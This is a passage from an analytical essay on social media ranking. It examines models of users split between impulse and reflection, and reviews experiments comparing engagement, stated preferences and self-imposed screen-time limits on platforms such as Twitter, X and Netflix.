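A user who turns down feuds gives up some value at first. Say that her system 2 values a feud at 8 and a lesson at 10. If most other users like feuds, the ranker will start with a feud. She can open every feud and get 8 each time, or she can refuse the first one, get nothing this time, and then get lessons worth 10 each. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next post relative to this one. Opening every feud is then worth 8/(1 − γ) to her, and refusing is worth 10γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better for her only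 if γ is above 0.8.

Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many posts ahead she takes into account:

Horizon needed = value of a lesson / (value of a lesson − value of a feud) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

A user who looks fewer than five posts ahead will open every feud and see nothing else. If a feud were worth 9 to her, she would have to look ten posts ahead to avoid this. The horizon she needs is longest when the two kinds of post are almost equally good, which is also when she loses least per post by opening every feud, so needing a long horizon does not always mean a serious problem.

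However, five is probably too low for a real feed. In the model, a single skip is enough to show which sort of user she is, because users who prefer feuds never skip one. Real people sometimes skip posts for reasons unrelated to their preferences, such as a phone call. Shirali also assumes that the ranker knows how each sort of user behaves and that the user knows what each post is worth to her. She may have to signal her preference again next time. In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but loves a certain singer when relaxing, so a music service has to find out in each session which to play.

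A cheap explicit signal makes this easier. Suppose the app has a small button for showing disinterest, which takes a little effort to press and does nothing else for her. She no longer has to refuse every feud to make her point. She can press the button and still open just under a quarter of them. The horizon she needs becomes:

[value of a lesson − (value of a feud × lesson minutes/feud minutes − effort)] / (value of a lesson − value of a feud)

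If we subtract 0.5 for her effort, this comes to (10 − (8 × 0.25 − 0.5))/2, or 4.25 posts instead of 5, a modest saving. If feuds held her for only 6.25 minutes, the same button would bring the horizon down to 2.05. Shirali concludes that even a small signal can reduce the burden significantly, which is true in the second case. But the button helps least when feuds are far more absorbing than lessons, which is when users most need help.

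The ranker in this model still maximises time spent, and it uses a press of the button only as evidence that the woodworker will open few feuds. If she pressed it and went on opening every feud, nothing in the ranker's objective would make it stop showing them. A request with its own weight in the ranking score can push feuds down even if she would open every one. X's negative weight for a predicted tap on "not interested" has a similar effect. Shirali's result therefore supports controls that take little effort to use as a source of information, but it doesn't establish whether the woodworker is entitled to have her request followed.

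Strategic skipping also weakens the case for treating behaviour as a record of users' tastes. If the woodworker skips feuds she would enjoy, a ranker that treats each skip as a sign of dislike gets her tastes wrong, although it may still show her what she wanted.

### Without a true self

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences, but philosophers and economists dispute whether a person's forward-looking side deserves that authority. The results change if we also count the passing pleasure of each post in the overrun. If that pleasure is worth half of W, a visit at p = 0.9 is worth 5.5 instead of 1. If it is worth all of W, the overrun leaves her no worse off, so moreishness does no harm.

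So calling the 19-post visit bad depends on siding with system 2. But whichever system we side with, we can't tell from its length whether the visit is bad, because it lasts 19 posts however we value the overrun. More data on length would not help us choose between the valuations.

The conflict between choice and value doesn't require two selves either. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, describe a single person who chooses among posts by a weighted sum of "enrichment", the value she gets from an item, and "temptation", its immediate pull. She can also choose something outside the app. Suppose she gives enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7, and the alternative is a game on her phone:

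| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on the history of furniture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Woodworking lesson | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Game on her phone | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.59 |

If the feed offers her only the lecture, she plays the game and gets 0.1, but if it offers the lesson, she watches it and gets 0.7. A ranker designed to enrich her should therefore recommend the lesson, even though the lecture is more enriching. The right recommendation depends on what else the user could be doing. One of the researchers behind the model once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. For a student who ought to be revising for an exam, it may be best to recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues think their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than social feeds,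 where people take in most posts almost as soon as they see them.

### If she doesn't see her lapses coming

The other large assumption in the Kleinberg model is that system 2 knows how long visits tend to last. The user doesn't need to know p or q, but she needs an accurate idea of what an average visit is worth. Because she has one, she quits at the right moment, and the platform can never leave her worse off than if it didn't exist.

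Suppose instead that she believes she can stop whenever she likes. At p = 0.95 she expects a visit worth 10, but the overrun averages 19 posts, so she gets −9. She comes back the next evening expecting 10 again, and if she never learns, she will keep coming back. Without foresight, the length of her visits is just as ambiguous as before, the harm can be greater, and the company doesn't see the sudden departure that might have warned it. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that when friends share posts through other apps, a user can start watching before system 2 has decided whether to visit.

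Two of the model's simplifications seem less important. The first is that, in the main version, System 2 loses interest all at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also try a version in which each post is worth a fixed fraction less than the last, and users behave in much the same way. The second is that users either visit or don't, which Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, call unsatisfactory because real people visit more or less often. Letting users differ in what else they could be doing partly fixes this.

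More seriously, the model leaves out the feed's effect on the user. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habit may play a major role in overuse. Habit could also distort the measure of utility. If a year of feuds leads the woodworker to neglect her workshop, her evenings away from the app may become less rewarding. If W fell from 1 to 0.5, the same feed at p = 0.9 would be worth 10.5 a visit instead of 1, and would seem to serve her far better only because her time away from it had become less rewarding.

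### Data that could tell the cases apart

Surveys are the most direct remedy. A company can give two versions of the feed to randomly chosen users and ask both groups how worthwhile their visits were. It has to compare the groups with each other, not just long visits with short ones. In the first example with p = 0.5, longer visits tend to be worth more because most of them are long for good reasons, yet the feed is worse than it was at p = 0. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if worth eventually declines as visits get longer within a single version, then p is higher than q. In that case, the company may want to help people stop.

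The platform can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the model, the overrun is the gap between intended and actual session length, so a user who wanted ten posts and saw nineteen has a p of 0.9. The overrun measures moreishness but is a poor target, because a feed that nobody opens has no overrun, and in the example where value rises with p, the best feed has an overrun of one post.

Both remedies rely on what people say, but some behaviour also helps, starting with how many people visit. Suppose W varies between users, while v = 2 and q = 0.9 for everyone. At p = 0, anyone whose alternative is worth less than 2 per post will visit. That limit drops to about 1.82 at p = 0.5 and about 1.05 at p = 0.9. As p rises, people with the best alternatives stop visiting first, while those who remain make longer visits. The increase in average visit length would look like progress, so a company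 also needs to count visitors to see the losses. Mosseri said that people used Instagram less on a following-only feed, but not whether they made fewer visits or shorter ones. Fewer visits would count against that feed, at least if people can foresee their lapses, but shorter visits would be ambiguous.

Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Meta, try to infer utility from the timing of return visits. They assume that every visit makes another more likely for a while. The effect is strong but fades quickly after a moreish visit, and lasts longer after a useful one. Given enough data, a statistical procedure can separate the two effects, and it recovered both in tests on simulated users.

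The mathematics shows that there are two effects, but calling the slow one "utility" is an assumption. A habit of visiting every night can also last, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. Their proof also requires that what a user sees does not depend on when she visited before, but real feeds learn from each visit.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compares visits longer and shorter than 20 minutes on a real platform and finds that people typically came back about 2.7 hours sooner after the longer ones. Either satisfied or compulsive users could produce this pattern. The comparison also isn't an experiment, so the difference may arise simply because heavy users make longer visits and return sooner. The same paper finds that scrolling past large numbers of posts is often a misleading sign that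 someone will stay with the platform, while saving posts is a good one. This is useful to a company that wants to keep its users, but it doesn't show whether staying serves those users well.

A company can learn more by changing p on purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues propose watching how users respond when it adds autoplay, which should raise p, or suggested breaks, which should lower it. If autoplay lengthens visits to gossip videos much more than visits to science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, they were probably already in the overrun. These inferences depend on the designer being right about what autoplay and breaks do. Kleinberg and colleagues say the designer cannot establish that from the data alone.

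*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind on 76 regular viewers in the United States. Half turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and the rest left it on. Turning it off shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes, from a usual length of about 56, and cut daily viewing by 21 minutes. The time between sessions did not change detectably, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

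In the Kleinberg model those 17.6 minutes are all overrun, because the wanted part of a visit doesn't depend on p. But viewers without autoplay had to reach for the remote, and some may have given up on an episode they wanted. Before the study 95% had said they felt in control of their time on Netflix, which could mean either that they had no lapses or that they didn't foresee them. Afterwards about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. They answered without knowing how much less they had watched. Telling them before asking would give a better idea of how many of those minutes they wanted back.

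## How far behaviour, requests and considered judgements differ in experiments

The scores in the three-post example were invented so that each standard would rank a different post first. Real people's clicks, requests and considered judgements may agree far more often than the woodworker's do. Several teams have tried to measure this, but they asked people about different things: whether they wanted more tweets like the one on the screen, which articles they would ideally read, or how long they wanted to spend on their phones. None of them collected a request in plain words and then observed what the same person did, as the woodworker's case would require, though field tests of controls come closer.

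### Tweets people say they want

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) compares these users' stated preferences about individual tweets with Twitter's predictions of what they would engage with. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker had picked for them and covered the page so that they could not read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. They mixed the two lists and asked, for every tweet, whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it. More than half of the participants took the survey more than once, bringing the total to 1,730 completed surveys.

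| Wants tweets like this? | All tweets, latest first | All tweets, ranked | Political tweets, latest first | Political tweets, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Overall, people liked the Twitter ranker's choices slightly better than the chronological list, but they liked its choices less among tweets they considered political or social. About one more in every twenty political tweets was unwanted in the ranker's list than in the chronological one, though people still wanted more than half of the political tweets the ranker picked. Both lists contained about the same number of political tweets, so by this measure the ranker must have done slightly better with everything else, such as entertainment and hobbies.

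Readers saw anger in 62% of the ranked political tweets, against 52% of those in the chronological list, and hostility towards the other political side in 44%, against 37%. The pattern was much the same when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets. After reading ranked tweets of all kinds, people felt angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. They felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side.

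Milli and colleagues preregistered five hypotheses, and only one failed. They had predicted that ranked tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, anxious or sad. They reasoned that platforms test their rankers for whether people come back, and that pleasant feelings bring people back. Ranked tweets did make readers happier, but they also made them angrier.

These results don't quite show a conflict between what people said and what they did, because participants did not click on anything in the study. Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time with the ranked timeline, but the ranker may still have predicted badly for some of these users. It may also have served aims other than engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked lists, roughly 8% of the total, and only 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer alleged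 at the time that Twitter had changed its code to spread his tweets more widely, which Musk denied. If Platformer was right, some unwanted tweets appeared because of Musk's preferences rather than the users' impulses.

### Ranking the same tweets by people's answers

The researchers then built a third list from the ten tweets each person had rated highest among the twenty or so they had judged, breaking ties at random. They also tried a version in which a tweet lost half a point if it expressed hostility towards the other political side. A "yes" was worth one point and "indifferent" none, so the penalty only affected the order of tweets that had received the same answer.

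The table compares each list with the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' chronological lists differed from one another.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by answers | By answers, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
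| Partisan leaning of the tweets | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |

Ranking tweets by whether people said they wanted them removed most of the anger and hostility that Twitter's ranking had added. The gain in happiness is less surprising than it looks, because people reported how each tweet made them feel just before or after saying whether they wanted it, and they probably wanted more of the tweets that cheered them up.

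The fall in hostility came almost entirely from showing people fewer tweets by their opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% under Twitter's ranking. Readers felt much the same about the two sides as they did after reading the tweets Twitter chose. Ranking by stated preferences made the feed more pleasant, but it may also have left people hearing less from those they disagree with.

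The version that penalised hostile tweets halved attacks on opponents, to 17%, and people wanted its tweets just as much. People had said yes to about thirteen of every twenty tweets and the list had only ten places, so the ranking could choose among the wanted tweets by how hostile they were. But the question had only three possible answers, so it couldn't show which of the thirteen a reader wanted most. A finer scale might have revealed that some people prefer the attacks, in which case avoiding them would have given those people tweets they wanted less.

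Other evidence suggests that the kind of group matters. As Milli and colleagues report, Amanda Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preferences did. Many people may favour their own race out of habit and reject this when they think about it, but favour their own party deliberately. If so, asking people what they want would correct the racial bias but preserve the partisan one.

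The experiment favoured ranking by answers, because the researchers knew each person's answer about every tweet. A platform would have to predict most answers from the few surveys people fill in. But the researchers had only twenty tweets per person to rank, and half of those had come from Twitter's ranker. A platform could choose from thousands of posts, and might find civil ones by political opponents that people would be glad to see.

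### Which behaviour agrees with what people say

"Behaviour" includes acts as different as reposting a friend's photograph and insulting a stranger. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at such acts separately in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 X users which found that the "For You" feed tended to boost posts that conflicted with people's values. It compares what people did with how much they said they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, which is close to a measure of reflective preference.

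A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then calculated how well the values in a set of posts matched the person's own ranking of those values, on a scale from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order).

| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
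| Posts X was more likely to boost | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The posts available from accounts people followed also matched their values, at 0.30 for both parties. So following, liking and reposting all agreed moderately with what people said they cared about. This supports relying on revealed preference, at least for acts that take a little thought. Replying did not match people's stated values, presumably because they often reply to argue. If so, a ranker that weights replies heavily will keep showing users more to argue with. Epstein and colleagues note that Twitter's 2023 code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, and in the August 2026 code the ratio for most posts was still ten to one. The conflict between X's feed and its users' values may therefore come partly from the weights the company chose.

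Epstein and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and have not tested it by changing the weights. Their data on behaviour are also limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65. The finding about what X boosts is firmer, though in a second, preregistered study the boosted posts conflicted only with Democrats' values and matched Republicans' values very slightly.

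Longer-term behaviour may agree with people's survey answers better than single clicks do. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers about posts in the ranking can make users more likely to keep coming back. They also cite an experiment by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues in which ranking hostile posts lower on Twitter did not reduce how often people liked and shared. If people say they don't want hostile posts and use the feed just as much without them, following their answers need not conflict with their behaviour. But how much people value these posts is separate from how much engagement the posts bring in, and a company that ranks them lower may still lose some replies.

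### Articles people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked about reflective preference more directly. In their first study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts about news articles and rated how much they "ACTUALLY" wanted to read each article and how much they would "IDEALLY" want to. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings from how likely a person was to read other articles now or save them for later.

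In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 articles in this second way. Each was then recommended one of ten further articles. Participants were randomly assigned to receive the article the models predicted they would actually want most, the one the models predicted they would ideally want most, or one picked at random from the ten. The "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

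Both models learned from what people said, although the word "actual" suggests clicks. The experiment compares a stated preference close to impulse with one close to reflection, and then records one choice. Participants answered on seven-point scales, except for the choice and the payment.

| Average response | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
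| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Khambatta and colleagues describe the ideal articles as getting "somewhat fewer clicks", but the fall from 52% to 40% is nearly a quarter, which few platforms would accept. People enjoyed these articles less but felt better off for reading them. The difference remained after they had finished reading, so misleading headlines can't explain it. A platform that ranked articles by answers to "Did you enjoy this?" would therefore recommend different ones from a platform that asked "Are you better off for it?", even though both would be using stated preferences.

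Participants could not leave and do something else, as people can on a feed. They could only accept the recommended article or turn it down, expecting to get a random one from a set of ten. Of those offered their supposedly ideal article, 60% turned it down, as did 48% of those offered the article they supposedly wanted most. Everyone then had to read the recommended article anyway, so the researchers could compare ratings without losing the people who would have skipped it. The ideal articles left people feeling better off whether or not they had chosen them.

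The payment result is weaker evidence than the ratings. Nobody had to pay, the difference was 35 cents a month, and in a pilot study almost half of the participants had said they would pay nothing. The result suggests that people see some value in the service, but a company could not use it to set a price.

Reading an article may also have changed what people wanted to read next. The researchers had expected the "actual" articles to make people keener to read similar ones, but this did not happen. Among people who had turned down the recommendation, those who then had to read an ideal article were more interested in similar ones than those who had to read an "actual" one. Nobody had predicted this, and the statistical evidence for a difference between people who accepted the recommendation and people who refused it is borderline, so the result may be chance. If it holds up, skipping a worthy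 article does not show that a user would have disliked it.

### Limits people set for themselves

The woodworker gives up nothing by saying that she would ideally read less gossip, but if she locked the app she would lose some access to it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used such locks in *Digital Addiction*, the screen-time experiment that Brown relies on. They compared what people do in the moment with what they choose for themselves in advance. The comparison covers only how long people use an app, so it can't show whether the woodworker would rather see lessons than feuds.

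In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Hamilton Project's policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026) gives the exact number as 1,933. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Allcott and colleagues treat addiction as habit combined with a lack of self-control, and they tested for each separately. In their terms, a person has a habit if using an app today makes her want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem if she uses it more today than she would have chosen in advance. She can have one without the other. For example, someone who plays the piano every day may find it hard to miss a day and be happy about that.

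To test for habits, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. They no longer had a financial reason to hold back, so the remaining difference suggests that a weaker habit had made the apps less attractive. It doesn't show whether they had regretted the habit.

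To study self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit once they had reached it. Someone who always does in the evening what she would have chosen that morning has no use for such a limit, which could only get in her way, for example by blocking a video from her sister that she needs to see. Someone who sets a limit anyway must expect to want more time on the app later than she would now choose. Demand for limits is therefore better evidence of a conflict within one person than a complaint about screen time is.

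78% of people set screen time limits for themselves without being paid to. The limits cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to them.

A wish to please the researchers, or confusion about the offer, is unlikely to explain the whole result. Allcott and colleagues note that their participants kept resetting and using the limits for 12 weeks, and that the effect declined only slightly. The people who used limits also tended to score higher on a questionnaire about phone addiction or to say they wanted to cut down. In a separate test, 24% said they valued the bonus more because it would give them a reason to use their phones less. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits to match their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that simply adding the feature to a phone would have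 had a smaller effect.

The same work also produced a larger figure, which is separate from the 22 minutes. The Hamilton Project summarises the research as showing that addiction drives about one third of social media use. That estimate comes from a mathematical model in which a lapse today strengthens the habit and increases use tomorrow. The model predicts that permanently removing self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. It assumes, among other things, that habits fade at a constant rate, and the six kinds of app include web browsers, which people also use for practical tasks such as looking up train times. The distinction between the two figures also matters in court. Brookings (2026) presents the findings alongside *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the March 2026 decision that found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms.

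Participants predicted their lapses fairly well. Those without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use. The model of divided users assumes that users have accurate expectations of this kind. Participants also foresaw that cutting down for money would leave them using the apps less afterwards, but in the weeks before the payments began, they reduced their use by only 12% as much as someone planning fully ahead would have.

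Both the limits and the payments brought people's screen time closer to what they called ideal, and people in both groups said they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or use them mindlessly. The payments also improved concentration but did not detectably change happiness or anxiety, so people who want to use their phones less don't necessarily become noticeably happier when they do.

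### How common the gaps are

Most of these experiments measured the gap where the researchers expected one. Khambatta and colleagues compared only the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles, since the others would have received the same article either way. They had also picked the ten articles because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed a lot. Even with these articles, the models' recommendations differed for only 448 of the 898 people in the first study. With ordinary articles, the models would presumably agree for more than half of the readers.

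Those 448 people also gave up little by switching. On a 100-point scale, they rated how much they actually wanted to read the ideal article only 4 points lower than the other one, but how much they ideally wanted to read it 15 points higher. Many of them faced a mild temptation and a fairly clear ideal. The woodworker's conflict is much harder for a ranker to resolve, because her predicted engagement with the feud is more than twice as high as with the lesson.

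Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In a survey, participants had one minute to scroll through an imitation feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same kinds of source and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The coins are the closest thing to a request in any of these studies. Participants gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage with the reliable sources significantly more.

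The interviews don't tell us how common such gaps are, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one. They removed just 4 people for lacking a gap and kept 34, but these figures are weak evidence that gaps are common because the definition was broad. A person had a gap if they engaged with any low-quality news in the imitation feed and then gave that kind of content one coin or none. Dividing ten coins among eight posts as evenly as possible leaves six posts with one coin each, so even a person with no strong views could qualify by liking a single low-quality news post. Kim and colleagues say they wanted to learn how people explain these gaps, not to show that they exist.

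In the interviews, participants chose one of three imagined people (a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative) and arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for that person. They then compared it with the same posts sorted by total engagement on Facebook. Their feeds put reliable sources higher and resembled the engagement order even less than random orders did. Participants found their own feeds more satisfying.

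It is hard to say whose preferences differed here, because one list showed what 20 people thought suitable for somebody else and the other showed what a large crowd had reacted to. Neither reflected a participant's own behaviour or her wishes for her own feed. Kim and colleagues also found that the stated-preference feeds mixed political views about as much as the engagement order did, and suggest that stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But they had deliberately included posts from both sides, and people may choose a wider range of views for an imagined free thinker than for themselves. The lopsided result from Twitter deserves more weight because its 806 participants judged tweets from their own feeds.

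The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. One participant liked a post about a conspiracy theory and then received many similar posts, which they had never wanted. The like may have been sincere, but as with the woodworker's tap on the feud, the mistake was to treat interest in one post as a wish for more.

| Study | What it compares | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Tweets Twitter's ranker picked, and tweets people said they wanted | None overall; about 6 percentage points more unwanted tweets in politics |
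| Epstein and colleagues | Engagement, and people's stated values | Moderate agreement for likes and reposts, almost none for replies |
| Khambatta and colleagues | What people actually and ideally wanted to read | Half of people would get the same article; for those who would not, 12 percentage points fewer chose the ideal one |
| Allcott and colleagues | Time spent, with and without limits people set in advance | 22 minutes a day, or 16% |
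| Kim and colleagues | One minute of reactions, and coins for an ideal feed | Unknown, because people without a gap were left out |

The gap between what people do and what they say they want is widest where something is tempting and people have a clear standard to judge it by, as with angry politics, scandal and time on the phone. It is small or absent for most of what people see and for acts such as reposting. Ranking every post by stated preferences instead of predicted engagement would therefore have limited benefit, since the two would produce similar results for much of the feed. The choice matters mainly for a minority of posts, though these may take up much of some people's evenings.

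### Answers given to please, and answers that cost nothing

Part of each gap could come from people trying to look better than they are. This risk was greatest for the 20 young adults, because they explained their choices to a researcher on a video call. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having participants choose news for imagined people, but participants could still try to make a good impression by choosing worthy news.

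Twitter users had less to gain by pretending, and their answers weren't especially flattering. They said they wanted over half of the ranker's political tweets and were happy to keep tweets that attacked their opponents, which someone posing as a calm and tolerant reader would have hidden. They may still have rejected a few angry tweets that they secretly enjoyed. The gap in politics was only about 6 percentage points, so a little pretence could account for much of it.

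In the main study of the experiment on articles, each participant judged only one recommendation and nobody had to compare an ideal self with an actual one, so participants couldn't easily guess the hypothesis. They may still have been more willing to say that financial advice left them better off than that a paternity scandal did, because the first answer is more respectable. But they readily admitted that they enjoyed the ideal articles less, which suggests they weren't just giving respectable answers. This concern does not apply to the difference in clicks, because participants believed they would have to read whatever they chose.

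The results on screen time limits are the hardest to dismiss, because people gave up something to have the limits and lived with them for weeks. But their later answers about sleep and mindless use may partly reflect a wish to show that the limits had worked.

None of the samples represents social media users in general. Participants in the Twitter study were younger than the Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). People who click on an advertisement for a study of screen time may worry about their phones more than most, but when Allcott and colleagues adjusted their sample to better match the national population, their estimate of the self-control problem increased. They also ran their experiment at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when people had fewer other things to do, though screen time and the effect of the limits stayed fairly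 steady as the pandemic went on.

Short follow-up is a more serious weakness. Twelve weeks is long enough to see whether people abandon a limit, but readers rated the articles minutes after a single recommendation. A reader may feel better off for having read about pensions but never open another such article, or may miss the scandals after a month of reading about pensions. The Twitter study has a similar problem. Although 447 people took part at least twice, they judged a new set of tweets each time, so the study can't show whether someone who wanted a tweet would still have wanted it days later.

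## Do people have settled wishes about their feeds?

Suppose the woodworker says tonight that she wants more posts like the one on her screen, and a week later says that she doesn't. She may have answered carelessly, or had no view until someone asked and formed one on the spot, or had a view that the week's scrolling changed. The same problem can affect her clicks and her considered judgements, which can also depend on how the app presents a choice and on what it has shown her lately.

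### Answers that depend on the question

After reviewing more than two decades of experiments, the psychologist Paul Slovic concludes in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that many preferences do not exist until someone asks about them. People work them out while answering, so the way someone asks helps to determine the answer.

Much of his evidence comes from bets. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

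| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips, 11 times in 12 | 24 chips, once in 12 | +9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips, twice in 12 | 5 chips, 10 times in 12 | +9 chips |

People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they later named the lowest price they would accept for each, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Someone who prefers the safe bet but puts a higher price on the long shot can lose money without playing either. An experimenter can sell her the long shot at the price she named, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back at her lower price.

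The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result with an experiment designed around thirteen objections, but the reversals persisted. Slovic thinks that people naming a price focus more on the sums a bet could pay, because a price is also a sum of money. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

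Another experiment he describes is closer to the woodworker's problem. People chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and said how much money each improvement was worth to them. In 41% of cases, they chose the air but put a higher value on the computer. Choosing makes people look for reasons, and there are nobler reasons for wanting clean air, but when they put a value on a computer, they think of familiar prices.

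A feed could produce the same pattern. The woodworker may choose lessons when asked whether she would rather have lessons or gossip, but give gossip 40 minutes when asked to divide an hour between them. Both answers may be sincere, and it isn't obvious which one reflects her real preference. The questions also differed between the experiments on feeds, which may explain some of the disagreement between their results.

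People may still have some settled preferences. Slovic's claim concerns choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and the woodworker can probably say at once, and again next year, that she has no interest in football. Two later teams of economists also removed the reversals by using markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A feed could offer the repetition and feedback if users could quickly see what their requests had done. But designing a feed is unfamiliar to most people, even those who have scrolled for years.

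### An interview before building the feed

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether better questions would help. They asked 400 Americans who regularly used X to describe a feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them. The other half wrote a second description using a form that told them to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel, and what to put first or avoid. For each person, the researchers built one feed from the first description and another from the interview or form, choosing from up to 20,000 posts on the social network Bluesky. Participants rated the top twenty posts in each feed and said which feed they preferred, without labels showing which was which.

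The interview had three stages. The first covered what the feed was for, such as relaxing or learning something useful. The second covered topics, including borderline ones that people might not have thought of. For example, a person who asked for posts about food might have to decide whether that included restaurant gossip. The third covered qualities such as tone, including how sharp the jokes should be. Most questions came with examples, and after each answer people marked the preference as mild, ordinary or essential.

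| Which feed people preferred | After the interview | After the form |
|---|---|---|
| The new feed | 48% | 33% |
| Neither | 23% | 37% |
| The feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. The form produced no reliable gain in the choice of feed or the ratings of posts. Many people wrote much the same description again, and some said they did not know what to write.

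Specific questions seem to have worked better than general advice because people leave out things that are obvious to them. One participant asked for sports news and got a first feed that was mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues they followed, the answer was American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another wanted news of "my community", and the interviewer learned that this meant northeast Ohio. The interview also prompted people to rule out things they disliked but had not thought to mention, such as advertising links.

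Some of the gain may have come from giving the ranker a longer text rather than from people thinking harder. After the interview, the language model wrote a long specification that described excellent, acceptable and worthless posts, while the form passed on only what the person had typed. The researchers could have separated the two effects by having the model expand the descriptions from the form in the same way.

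The participant from Ohio clearly had a wish before the interview and had only failed to express it. Other answers are harder to classify. A Buffalo Bills fan, asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could show some excitement, chose "factual" and marked it as essential. The fan may have felt this for years or decided it in that moment. Participants often echoed the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues describe the problem mainly as people's difficulty in articulating what they want, but they also conclude that people often construct their preferences during the interview.

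People who had been interviewed gave lower ratings to the posts from their own first description than people who had filled in the form did. They may have known better by then what they wanted, or the interview may have made them fussier and so helped create the dissatisfaction that its feed then relieved. The study took about 40 minutes and measured only immediate reactions. A follow-up could help settle the question by giving different people different suggestions and asking them a month later whether they still liked their feeds.

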